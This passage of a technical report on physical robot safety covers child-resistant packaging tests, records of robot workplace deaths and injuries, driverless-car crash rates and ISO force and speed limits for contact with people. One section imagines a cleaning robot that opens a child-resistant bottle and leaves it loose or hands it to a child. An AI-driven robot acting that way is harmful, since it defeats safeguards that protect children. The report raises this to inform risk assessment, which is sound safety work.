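| 50 | 0–3 | 11 or more | 0–5 | 15 or more |
| 100 | 4–10 | 19 or more | 6–15 | 25 or more |
| 150 | 11–18 | 26 or more | 16–25 | 35 or more |
| 200 | 19–30 | 31 or more | 26–40 | 41 or more |

The early limits are stricter than 15% because a small group can give a lucky result. Suppose that 15% of all children this age could open a package within five minutes. In a group of 50, seven or eight children would open it on average, and the chance that three or fewer would is about 5%. If CPSC allowed seven openings at that stage, roughly half of such packages would pass. The calculation assumes that each child succeeds or fails independently, which is not quite true when children can watch each other.

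For packs that hold each tablet separately, the test is stricter when the medicine is more toxic. A child counts as having got into the pack after opening more than eight units, or enough units to cause serious illness or injury in a child weighing 25 pounds (11.4 kilograms), whichever number is lower.

Adults must also be able to use the package. CPSC requires a panel of 100 people aged 50 to 70, at least 90% of whom must open it within five minutes and then open and properly close an identical one within a minute. People who can't open the first package try two ordinary containers, and they aren't counted if they can't manage those either. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) announced the change to this panel from one aged 18 to 45, whose members presumably found stiff caps easier to open. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which adopted the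 new test for pesticides, agreed with CPSC that more people would buy and properly use packages that were easier to open. A stronger cap can therefore protect children less if it leads adults to leave it off.

A pass means that most children of about four can't get into the package within ten minutes. The test does not measure how many poisonings the package prevents, which also depends on whether adults close it and where they leave it.

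### The standard for cigarette lighters

CPSC took a similar approach to lighters in a 1993 standard (16 CFR 1210). According to CPSC's *Findings* (2012), fires started by children playing with lighters killed about 160 people a year between 1988 and 1990, about 150 of them in fires started by children under 5. The standard covers disposable and novelty lighters but not most of the expensive refillable ones.

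The children in this test use a dummy lighter. CPSC's related standard for multi-purpose lighters requires the dummy to match the real product in everything that affects how hard it is to operate, and to give a signal instead of a flame. For cigarette lighters, a model passes if no more than 10 of the first 100 children operate it and fails if 19 or more do. If 11 to 18 do, another 100 children try, and the model fails if 31 or more of the 200 operate it.

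CPSC's *Requirements for cigarette lighters* (2011) adds that the child-resistant mechanism must reset itself after every use, so an adult can't forget to lock the lighter. A medicine cap protects children only if someone closes it fully.

At least 85% of the children must fail to operate the lighter, a figure CPSC chose partly on economic grounds. It expected that an 80% minimum would save manufacturers a little money but reduce safety disproportionately, and it thought that many firms could not meet a 90% minimum. CPSC also recognised that some adults might go back to matches if lighters were awkward to use, which would undo part of the benefit.

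Before the rule took effect, CPSC predicted that the standard would cost about $90 million a year, or around 20 cents a lighter, and bring benefits of $205 to $270 million. It put the total annual cost of these fires at $385 million, so it expected to prevent 53% to 70% of the damage.

Deaths fell afterwards. NFPA's figure of 80 deaths a year for 2007 to 2011 covers all fire-play, including play with matches, yet it is half of CPSC's earlier figure for lighters alone. But this comparison has no control group, the two bodies compiled their figures separately, and fewer smokers and more smoke alarms would also have reduced deaths. Isolating the effect of the standard requires comparing fires started by children under 5 with fires started by older children, because smoking habits and smoke alarms affect both groups, while the mechanism mainly stops the younger one.

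### Controls that are easy to operate on purpose

Designers often have to do the opposite and make a control usable by as many people as possible. US accessibility rules limit the force needed to operate parts such as door handles and taps in public buildings to 5 pounds (about 22 newtons). The rules also reduce the skill needed by requiring that people can operate these parts with one hand and without tight grasping, pinching or twisting of the wrist.

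A robot whose motors can push with at most 100 newtons still has more than four times the force needed to operate any control that meets the rule. A simple gripper or even a blunt rod can press down a lever handle. Assessors should therefore not count a closed accessible door as a barrier to a mobile robot unless trials show that the robot can't get through it.

Making such controls stiffer would stop weak robots from operating them, but would also make them harder to use for the people the rules are meant to help. Where a robot must not operate something, the designer needs a barrier that distinguishes people from robots by something other than strength, such as a badge reader if the robot has no badge.

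### Protections that disappear when a robot can open them

Suppose a family keeps drain cleaner in a child-resistant bottle under the sink and buys a cleaning robot that can open the bottle. If the robot leaves the cap loose, puts the open bottle on the floor or hands it to a four-year-old who asks for it, the cap no longer protects the child. This can happen even if the robot does each step of the cleaning correctly and doesn't directly hurt anyone.

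In an ordinary risk assessment, the assessor would list drain cleaner as a hazard and check whether the robot might spill it, but would probably not list the bottle's child-resistant cap as a safeguard, because the family never thought of it as part of the robot's safety system. The same applies to stair gates, cupboard latches and medicine boxes. All of these safeguards depend on anyone skilled enough to open them also knowing why they should stay closed, which is roughly true of people but need not be true of robots.

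An assessor can find these protections by going through the house and checking which lids, latches and gates are there to stop a child or a pet. The robot must either be banned from opening them or be able to close them again reliably. A lighter that relocks itself can't be left unlocked, but a child may still be standing next to the robot while the flame is lit.

### The panel test as a model for a skill threshold

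CPSC tests whether a package is child-resistant by giving it to children and counting how many open it. A standard based on a property of the cap, such as the torque needed to turn it, would have been cheaper to check, but children also use their teeth, copy each other and find tricks that a designer didn't foresee. Testing with children measures all of these abilities together, without CPSC having to explain them.

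A skill threshold for robots could use the same elements: a defined task, fixed time and help, a count of successes, and a pass limit set in advance. The demonstration halfway through is particularly useful because it separates what the children can work out alone from what they can do after watching someone once. Many robots also learn from demonstrations, so a test without one could seriously underestimate what they can do.

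The ten-minute limit suits children, who get bored, better than a robot, which can keep trying for hours. A pass rate of 85% may also be far too lenient for a robot that could try the same latch every day. Testing 200 copies of one robot running the same software is closer to testing one child 200 times, so testers would have to vary the objects, lighting and starting positions to learn as much as they would from 200 children. They would also have to repeat the test after software updates.

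## What the records of robot accidents show

An assessor can find records of harm done by robots in three US datasets on workplace injuries, which cover deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims. News reports add a few incidents in public places. Almost nobody has published how many hours the robots ran or how long people spent near them. The main exception is driverless cars, whose operators count the miles driven.

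### Two deaths in Michigan, 1979 and 1984

In January 1979, a machine at a Ford plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* describes it as a one-ton robot built to retrieve parts from storage. It was working too slowly, and Williams was fetching a part himself when its arm hit him in the head. In a later dispute over who should pay, Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals wrote that Williams had entered the third level of the storage area to investigate a malfunction. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that the robot kept working and nobody found him for 30 minutes. His family argued that the machine lacked even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million.

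The second death is better documented. On 21 July 1984 a 34-year-old operator was working with a robot that took castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a tank and put them in a press. It repeated its 27 programmed steps about once a minute. He got past the safety rail, perhaps to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air hose, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports that the robot stalled with its movement unfinished and kept pressing on his chest. A colleague found him after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. The operator died five days later.

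X-rays showed no damage to his bones, and the coroner saw no signs of crushing. He had gone into cardiopulmonary arrest, so prolonged pressure on his chest probably killed him, rather than a blow. This is quasi-static contact, in which a robot clamps part of the body against something fixed, and robot standards set separate force limits for it. The employer had installed the pole as a safety measure to stop the arm from swinging too far.

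In CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), investigators from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) called the 1984 case the first documented robot death in the United States, "based on information available to NIOSH". They had probably not heard of Williams. The county coroner had reported the 1984 death through a voluntary scheme for deaths involving products, which passed work-related cases on to NIOSH. The institute could easily miss a death that nobody reported this way, even one that led to a lawsuit. People may also have considered the Ford machine a storage system, not a robot. Layne, who works at NIOSH, now gives 1979 as the year of the first death.

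### Deaths at work, 1992–2017

For the years after these two cases, Layne searched a national census of fatal work injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news articles and other sources. The census has no code for robots, so he searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each match to check that a robot was involved.

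Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them (83%) and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases (78%) the robot touched the victim while moving under its own power. The rest could include indirect deaths, because he would also have counted someone who fell from a height while repairing a robot.

The census classes 25 of the 41 deaths as people caught in running machinery and only five as people struck by an object or equipment. Being trapped therefore seems to have killed far more people than being struck. A speed limit softens a blow, but it does much less to protect someone whom a slow, strong arm is pinning against a press or a pole.

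Someone was doing maintenance in 24 of the 41 cases. The descriptions specify the work in 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 it was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are short jobs, and a worker may be tempted to do them without switching off the power.

Layne believes he missed some deaths, because his search terms left out phrases such as "manipulator" and "autonomous mobile robot" and some of the descriptions were very short. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases from the first 13 years and 73% of those from the last 13. This may only mean that officials wrote fuller descriptions later, so he treats such shares as minimums. The census also leaves out anyone who was not at work, such as a customer or a child.

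### Severe injuries, 2015–2022

Employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, when an accident costs a worker a body part or an eye or puts the worker in hospital. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents among these reports:

| | Stationary robots | Mobile robots |
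|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 54 | 23 |
| Injuries | 66 | 27 |
| Main types of injury | Finger amputations, and fractures of the head and torso | Fractures of the legs and feet |

The difference presumably comes from the machines' shapes. A stationary arm has a gripper or tool near the worker's hands and can swing at head height, while a vehicle usually makes contact near the ground. An assessor can therefore use a robot's shape to guess which parts of the body it will injure. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, since a sensor designed to detect a whole person may miss a hand.

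These reports leave out injuries such as a cut that needs stitches but no hospital stay. They also leave out accidents that employers report to Michigan and the roughly 20 other states that run their own workplace safety agencies. This gap is serious because Michigan tied with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's count, with six each. Sanders and colleagues also ask for more detailed and structured descriptions of the accidents.

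### Compensation claims in Ohio, 2001–2020

Workers' compensation claims also include minor injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state insurer's database by keyword and found 2,399 claims. Three reviewers read each one and judged that 1,076 involved a robot. That is about 54 a year in a single state, compared with fewer than ten a year in the OSHA study, which covered much of the country but only severe injuries.

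Of the 1,076 claims, 917 (85%) were medical-only, meaning the worker needed treatment but missed no more than seven days of work. The other 159, including one for a death, accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million total cost. Six people whose injuries left them permanently unable to work accounted for about half of the total.

Many of these claims provide little information about a robot's physical capability. About a fifth were for overexertion, for example from lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading a machine, and another tenth were for falls, slips and trips. In 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time. A back strain from carrying a gripper is a robot-related injury, but a limit on the robot's force would not have prevented it.

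Suresh and colleagues classed 815 claims (75.7%) as "collaborative", a label that referred to the application, such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding, and not to the model of robot. Two reviewers read a one- to three-sentence description of each accident and chose between "collaborative", "autonomous/automatic" and "undetermined". A third looked at the cases on which they disagreed. A worker who fed parts to a large conventional welding robot could have ended up in the "collaborative" category, so the 75.7% should not be read as the share of injuries caused by collaborative robots, or cobots, which manufacturers design to work beside people.

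In 590 of the claims, the reviewers also could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. Since there were only 1,076 claims in all, at least 329 must have been both "collaborative" and of unknown cage status, which means the reviewers decided that a person and a robot were working together without knowing whether there was a fence between them. The dates also give reason for doubt, because the claims begin in 2001, while the safety standards for collaborative arms that Suresh and colleagues mention came out in 2012 and 2016.

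The yearly number of claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, which is plausible. But they could not calculate rates because they had no reliable employee counts, so the fall could also reflect fewer workers near robots or fewer employers insured with the state. The data also exclude the largest employers, which mostly insure themselves, and some injured workers who never file a claim, for instance because they fear retaliation.

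### How little skill the robots had

The robots in the best-described deaths were mostly repeating a fixed movement while someone was within reach. The robot in the 1984 Michigan death was repeating a sequence of 27 steps. Sanderson and colleagues also describe four earlier deaths in Japan. One man climbed a safety fence to make a repair, and the robot pushed him into a grinding machine. Another climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. A third restarted a robot before he was clear of it, and the fourth was still within reach of a welding robot when a colleague started it. In all five deaths, the robot struck the victim from behind and pushed or crushed him against other equipment.

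A more recent death in a Michigan factory involved several robots in neighbouring welding cells. According to a case summary from Michigan State University, a worker had entered the cells to make minor adjustments without locking off the power. A robot brought a part in from the next cell and crushed her head between the part and the fixture the robot was loading. The case closely resembles the death of Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician in Ionia, Michigan, in July 2015. Her husband sued, blaming a malfunctioning robot, according to Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman’s Death*. A robot placing parts as programmed could have killed someone in the same way.

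In terms of the five questions about triggering acts, the robot in these accidents needed enough force to trap a person. It needed no precision, because the victim was already in its path, and it had no deadline. The steps were part of its normal job, and it supplied the energy itself. A strong machine needs almost no skill to kill a person within its reach. Most of the skill involved was the workers' ability to climb a fence or find a gap in the rails.

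A small increase in a machine's abilities can add a hazard. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes the death of a warehouse worker in Washington State in 2015. A driverless forklift had detected an obstruction, stopped and sounded an alarm. Investigators believe that the man went to pull a piece of plastic off the forks without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably crouching under the raised forks, outside the sensor's view. Once the plastic was gone, the forks came down on him because the forklift could resume work without anyone pressing a button.

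The same investigators describe two accidents with demolition robots that were entirely under human control. One operator bumped the remote control on his waist against the machine, which moved and pinned him to a wall. Another was pressing his machine's breaker into concrete when the machine shifted and a stabilising leg crushed his foot. Both men survived with severe injuries. An assessor should therefore not treat a human operator as a complete safeguard, especially when the operator has to stand close to the machine.

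These records contain very little about robots releasing energy from something else, as the worker with the air hose did at Illiopolis. Only two of the 1,076 Ohio claims were for fires and explosions, and they cost $906 in total. But most of the robots were bolted to a factory floor and did one job, so they had few opportunities to open a valve or leave a stove on. The small number of claims is weak evidence about a home robot that will have such opportunities every day.

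### Incidents in public places

Robots have also hurt people who had no training and were not at work. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm at a tournament in Moscow gripped a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. The robot was meant to pick up whatever stood on a particular square, and the boy's hand was there. Sergey Lazarev, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the boy had not given the robot time to answer his move. The arm did not need to be heavy or fast to cause the injury, because a finger breaks easily and the gripper held on to it.

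In 2026 a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, kicked a young child in the stomach during a martial arts show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. According to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, the child fell in pain but was not seriously hurt. Corriere Toscano's *Cina, robot colpisce un bambino con un calcio nello stomaco* mentions online claims that an employee was controlling the robot remotely, which officials have not confirmed. If the claims are true, the incident is not evidence of how well the robot can detect a child, but it still shows that the robot's kick is powerful enough to knock one down.

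The previous month, another robot tripped and fell during a school sports day in the same region, and kept kicking and moving erratically. NDTV reports that the performers stepped back, and mentions no injuries. The broken finger is the only serious injury reported in the three incidents.

None of these incidents would appear in the datasets on work injuries, even if they had happened in the US. News reports fill some of the gap, but journalists are more likely to cover an incident that someone filmed, such as a robot kicking a child, because the video will attract millions of viewers. They may never report that a delivery robot bruised someone's ankle.

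### Driverless cars

A driverless car is a mobile robot that is heavy and fast enough to kill. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists several high-profile cases. An Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a robotaxi service owned by General Motors, dragged a woman 20 feet (6 metres) after a human driver had hit her. A car from Waymo, another robotaxi company, hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, in 2026. Like the kick in Xinjiang, these cases don't show how often such harm occurs, but for driverless cars researchers can calculate a rate by dividing crashes by miles driven.

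*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles with no human behind the wheel. They worked out how often human drivers crash from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes, and compared 11 types of crash separately. A summary on the website Human Progress gives these reductions in crashes relative to human drivers in the same areas:

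| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Intersection crashes with a reported injury | 96% |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 93% |
| Crashes with pedestrians | 92% |
| Crashes with cyclists | 82% |
| Crashes with motorcyclists | 82% |
| Side-impact crashes | 74% |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), compared 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers between 2021 and 2024, as CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds* reports. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. Crashes with injuries were 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

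This result is based on fairly few crashes. Waymo reported 736, but IIHS judged that 22% would normally have gone to the police, and 64 happened while the car was driving itself, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. If the comparison used those 64, Waymo's rate was about 1.3 crashes per million miles, which implies about 4 per million for human drivers.

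The result also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA notes that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes would be reported to the police. It adds that the study covers only collisions, and so omits dangers such as blocking an emergency vehicle.

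Waymo has since reported a total of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 on its website. For the first 220 million, the company claims 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer, according to the trade publication EVwire. That works out to about 48 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Because chance has a large effect on a count as low as three, the data fit a true reduction of anywhere from about 82% to 99%, even if the figure of 48 is exactly right.

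These rates are evidence against judging risk by power alone. A driverless car can deliver as much energy as an ordinary car, yet it seems to crash considerably less often, so the improvement must come from how it perceives and decides. The rates also cast some doubt on the claim that drivers cause 94% of crashes, because removing the driver has not removed 94% of police-reportable crashes. But they apply to one company's cars on roads it chose to serve, and cannot be applied to a forklift or a humanoid, which has a different body and software.

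### Why accident counts cannot rank robot types

All three work datasets contain more accidents with stationary robots than with mobile ones, but in very different proportions:

| Dataset | Stationary | Mobile | Stationary cases per mobile case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1992–2017 (Layne) | 34 | 7 | 4.9 |
| Severe accidents, 2015–2022 (Sanders and colleagues) | 54 | 23 | 2.3 |
| Ohio claims, 2001–2020 (Suresh and colleagues) | 937 | 64 | 14.6 |

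None of the three datasets includes the time people spent around each type of robot, so we can't tell from them which type is more dangerous. The first row shows about five times as many deaths involving stationary robots as mobile ones. Stationary robots would be about five times as deadly per hour only if people had spent equal time around both types. If people spent five times as long around stationary robots, the death rates would be about the same, and if they spent 50 times as long, mobile robots would be about ten times as deadly per hour.

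The number of accidents per robot helps only a little in judging risk, because it doesn't account for how much time people spend near the robots. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish figure of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. If each robot ran for 4,000 hours that year, there was one accident per 160,000 robot-hours. If someone was within reach for only one in 50 of those hours, there was one accident for every 3,200 hours that a person spent near a robot. The second rate is much more relevant to a technician who has to enter a robot arm's cage.

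Of the 41 deaths, 24 happened during maintenance. If maintenance took up 2% of the robots' operating time, the death rate per hour would be about 70 times higher during maintenance than at other times. The 2% is only an assumption, and the census has no measured figure to replace it.

Trends in deaths have the same weakness. Layne found roughly the same number of deaths in each five-year period, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 a year in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. Robots may well have become safer per hour, but these figures can't establish that, because the deaths were only those in the United States and a new robot behind a good fence can run all year with hardly anyone near it.

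The strength of an injury-free record as evidence of safety also depends on how many hours it covers. If injuries happen at random at an average rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *N* hours is e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. An injury-free record of *N* hours therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*N*. For a home robot with 10,000 injury-free hours near people, the true rate could still be as high as one injury per 3,300 hours. At that rate, a family that spends two hours a day near the robot would average one injury about every four and a half years.

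Collecting better data need not take long. A thousand such homes would add 10,000 hours every five days, and a robot can log its running time and, if its sensors allow, the time people spend within reach. Manufacturers would have to publish those hours along with every injury. Safety agencies would also need a standard injury code for robots, which Schoonover and colleagues say is lacking. They would need the robot's model number too, which Suresh and colleagues want in injury reports.

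## Setting limits on force, speed and mass

Accident records rarely show how hard or how fast a robot hit someone, so designers can't derive speed limits from them. The limits in robot standards come from experiments in which researchers pressed or struck volunteers, crash-test dummies and measuring springs. These limits apply to power and force limiting, in which a robot runs without a fence and may touch people as long as the force and pressure stay below set values.

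ISO published these values in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. It has since carried the contact limits over unchanged into ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for complete industrial robot installations (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). The EU listed both parts of ISO 10218 in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A manufacturer who follows both parts can now presume that a robot meets the requirements they cover in the Machinery Directive, the predecessor of the Machinery Regulation.

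### The pressure at which contact starts to hurt

Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a metal block, 14 millimetres square with rounded edges, against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded the pressure at which each person first felt pain. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, commissioned the study. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists pressure limits ranging from 110 newtons per square centimetre at the temple and jaw muscle to 300 at the pad of the forefinger.

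Each limit is the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three-quarters of them would have felt some pain at the limit. A robot that stays just below it can therefore still hurt most people slightly.

Pressure limits matter most for edges and corners. A broad or padded surface can press so lightly that the skin hardly feels it, yet still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over. DGUV therefore also limits the total force, and a robot has to meet both limits. Unlike the pressure limits, the force limits are based on a review of 180 publications and are set to keep injuries below grade 1 (minor) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

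| Body part | Pressure limit, clamped (N/cm²) | Force limit, clamped (N) | Force limit, free to move away (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | 130 |
| Face | 110 | 65 | 65 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 |

Clamping is quasi-static contact. The last column gives the limits for transient contact, which lasts less than half a second. The body tolerates a short load better than a long one, so these limits are twice the quasi-static ones, except at the head. The factor of two comes from two older publications, which gave it as a minimum.

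The force limits have weaker evidence behind them than the rest of the table. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, by Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, calls them preliminary because nobody had verified the data behind them. The researchers tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a block or a foam disc into the volunteer at 1 millimetre per second until the volunteer pressed a switch. For impacts, they swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms a little faster each time until a blow hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles beforehand. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of the nerves beside it.

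Men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so a single limit does not protect both equally. Fraunhofer IFF, the German research institute where Behrens works, has calculated new limits from tests of this kind and proposes them as replacements for those in ISO/TS 15066. A revision began in June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, so some of the limits are likely to change.

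### Why pain and injury are different thresholds

Pain depends heavily on how concentrated a load is. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy. The needle causes sharp pain, while the ball causes dull pain or none. Injury occurs when tissue fails, and researchers have measured, for example, how much energy a piece of skull absorbs before it breaks. Such results vary less between people than reports of pain do, but they come mostly from cadavers, dummies and reconstructed accidents, and they give little information about bruises and other minor injuries in living people.

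Standards base their limits on pain because it usually occurs at lower forces than injury. In early tests on arms and legs, Behrens and colleagues found that the forces that caused pain were well below those that could injure. Keeping a robot under the pain threshold therefore leaves a safety margin, though its size is unknown.

A pain limit doesn't show how badly a harder impact would injure someone. A robot that exceeds the limit by half might leave a bruise or break a bone, and an assessor needs to know which. The duration of contact also matters. In the 1984 death in Michigan, a stalled robot kept pressing on a man's chest. DGUV requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards contain little on long contact, such as when a robot and a person carry something together.

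### Crash tests with robots

Robotics researchers first borrowed their injury measures from the car industry, chiefly the Head Injury Criterion. The score is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, raised to the power of 2.5 and multiplied by the duration in seconds, for whichever part of the impact gives the highest result. US crash tests for cars allow a score of up to 700.

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger tested a lightweight arm from the German Aerospace Center at a car crash-test facility in *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*. In *The "DLR Crash Report"* (2009), Haddadin and others checked the earlier findings with the standard equipment of ADAC, the German automobile club. Park, Haddadin and Albu-Schäffer (2011) concluded that the criterion is a poor measure for robots. No service robot of the time exceeded the criterion's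 critical values, because robots move much more slowly than cars in crash tests.

A person can be hurt despite a low score, because the criterion mainly measures the danger of brain injury. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger point out in *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that facial bones can break at typical robot speeds.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a heavy robot strikes a 4.4-kilogram head and brings it from rest to 2 metres per second in 5 milliseconds. The average acceleration is about 41 times that of gravity, and the score is about 53, less than a tenth of what car tests allow. But the average force is 1,760 newtons, 27 times the limit for the face in the table above. Haddadin's group therefore recommended looking at the force that breaks a bone and how far the chest is compressed.

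In those examples the head is free to move. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes a harsher experiment, in which researchers drove a 200-kilogram mobile robot at 2 and 6 kilometres an hour into a child dummy fixed to a wall. The robot carried about 31 joules at the lower speed and 278 at the higher speed, which is only a brisk walking pace. A child standing against a wall cannot be pushed aside, so the body absorbs far more of that energy than it would if the child were free to move.

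### The two-body formula

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, ISO treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the soft tissue of the struck body part. The derivation takes five steps:

1. A robot of mass *m*R moves at speed *v* towards a body part of mass *m*H, which is at rest.
2. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the force on the tissue is greatest.
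3. Momentum is conserved, which fixes their common speed. The energy of motion has by then fallen by ½μ*v*². Here μ is the reduced mass, *m*R*m*H/(*m*R + *m*H), which is always smaller than either of the two masses.
4. The spring has stored this energy. A spring of stiffness *k* under a force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*.
5. Setting the two expressions equal gives the highest permissible speed, *v* = *F*/√(μ*k*), where *F* is now the force limit.

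The formula uses relative speed, so the robot's permitted speed is lower when a hand is reaching towards it. It doesn't matter whether the robot and the hand bounce apart or stay together after the collision. Zanella and colleagues point out that the tissue has already borne the greatest force by then, although ISO's own derivation assumes no rebound.

Both masses are estimates. ISO takes the robot's as half the mass of its moving parts, plus the mass of whatever it carries (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*). The true value can be lower or higher, depending on the robot arm's pose and the direction of the blow. For the person, ISO allows for the body parts attached to the one struck. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms but counts as 2, because the upper arm moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8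 kilograms but counts as 75, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull the leg away.

### One arm against a hand and a chest

The arm made by the German company Franka Emika has a mass of 5.54 kilograms in the formula when it carries nothing. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list a force limit of 140 newtons for both the hand and the chest, with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand and 25 for the chest. DGUV gives the same force limits and stiffnesses for these and every other body part. The effective mass is 0.6 kilograms for a hand and 40 for a chest.

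If the hand is free to move away, the force limit doubles to 280 newtons. The reduced mass is 5.54 × 0.6 / 6.14, or 0.54 kilograms, and the stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre. The permissible speed is therefore 280/√(0.54 × 75,000), or about 1.39 metres per second.

When something holds the hand in place, it behaves like an immovable mass, and the reduced mass rises to the robot's full 5.54 kilograms. Zanella and colleagues recommend calculating clamped contact in this way, which ISO does not spell out. The results are:

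| Permissible speed (m/s) | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Free to move away, 280 N | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Clamped, 280 N allowed for a brief peak | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Clamped, 140 N throughout | 0.22 | 0.38 |

The speed limit is higher for contact with a free hand than with a free chest, even though the force limit is the same and the hand is stiffer. This is because the hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside. At 1.39 metres per second, the robot arm has 5.3 joules of kinetic energy, but only about 0.5 joules goes into compressing the hand.

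Clamping reverses the order and cuts the permitted speed for the hand by a factor of more than six. If a designer chooses 1.39 metres per second and the hand is resting against a table, the formula predicts a force of about 900 newtons, more than three times the higher limit. An assessor can't tell whether the robot's speed is acceptable without knowing what is behind the worker's hand.

The load also affects the speed limit more in clamped contact. Adding a 3-kilogram pan lowers the limit for a free hand only from 1.39 to 1.37 metres per second, because the limit still depends mostly on the hand's small mass. With the hand clamped at 140 newtons throughout, the limit falls by about a fifth, from 0.22 to 0.17 metres per second.

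If the robot can't detect which part of the body it might hit, the designer has to assume it will hit the face. For the same arm, the formula gives 0.15 metres per second for a free head and 0.10 for a clamped one, and Zanella and colleagues publish the same two values. At 0.10 metres per second, an arm takes ten seconds to move one metre, so designers have a strong incentive to lay out the job so that the arm stays away from people's heads. DGUV requires this anyway wherever the layout allows it.

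An assessor is safer recalculating a published speed than copying it, because not every published speed follows from the force limits. Zanella and colleagues' figures imply about 2.0 metres per second for a free hand at the same robot mass, compared with 1.39 here. They may have worked from the pressure limits, which allow a higher speed for the hand if the contact area is large enough. They argue that doubling the contact area lets the robot move twice as fast, but under DGUV's rules this holds only while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. On the back of the hand, the force limit becomes the stricter one at around 0.7 square centimetres if the pressure is even, and increasing the area further doesn't allow a higher speed.

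### What happened when researchers measured the forces

In *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper named after the specification, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the specification's definitions of contact conflict. One passage distinguishes clamping from free contact by whether the person can move away, while another also considers how long the contact lasts. Many collaborative arms back off as soon as they detect a collision, so they may squeeze a trapped hand for less than half a second. An assessor could classify this as clamping and allow 140 newtons, or as transient contact and allow 280. In the example above, the arm may move at 0.22 metres per second under the first classification and 0.43 under the second.

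They then tested four commercial arms against a fixed measuring device with a spring as stiff as a hand. For each arm they calculated the speed at which the force should reach 280 newtons with an immovable hand, and rounded it down a little. The table gives the highest force they measured at each of two positions:

| Arm | Speed (m/s) | Near the centre of the workspace (N) | Further out (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
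| Franka Emika | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
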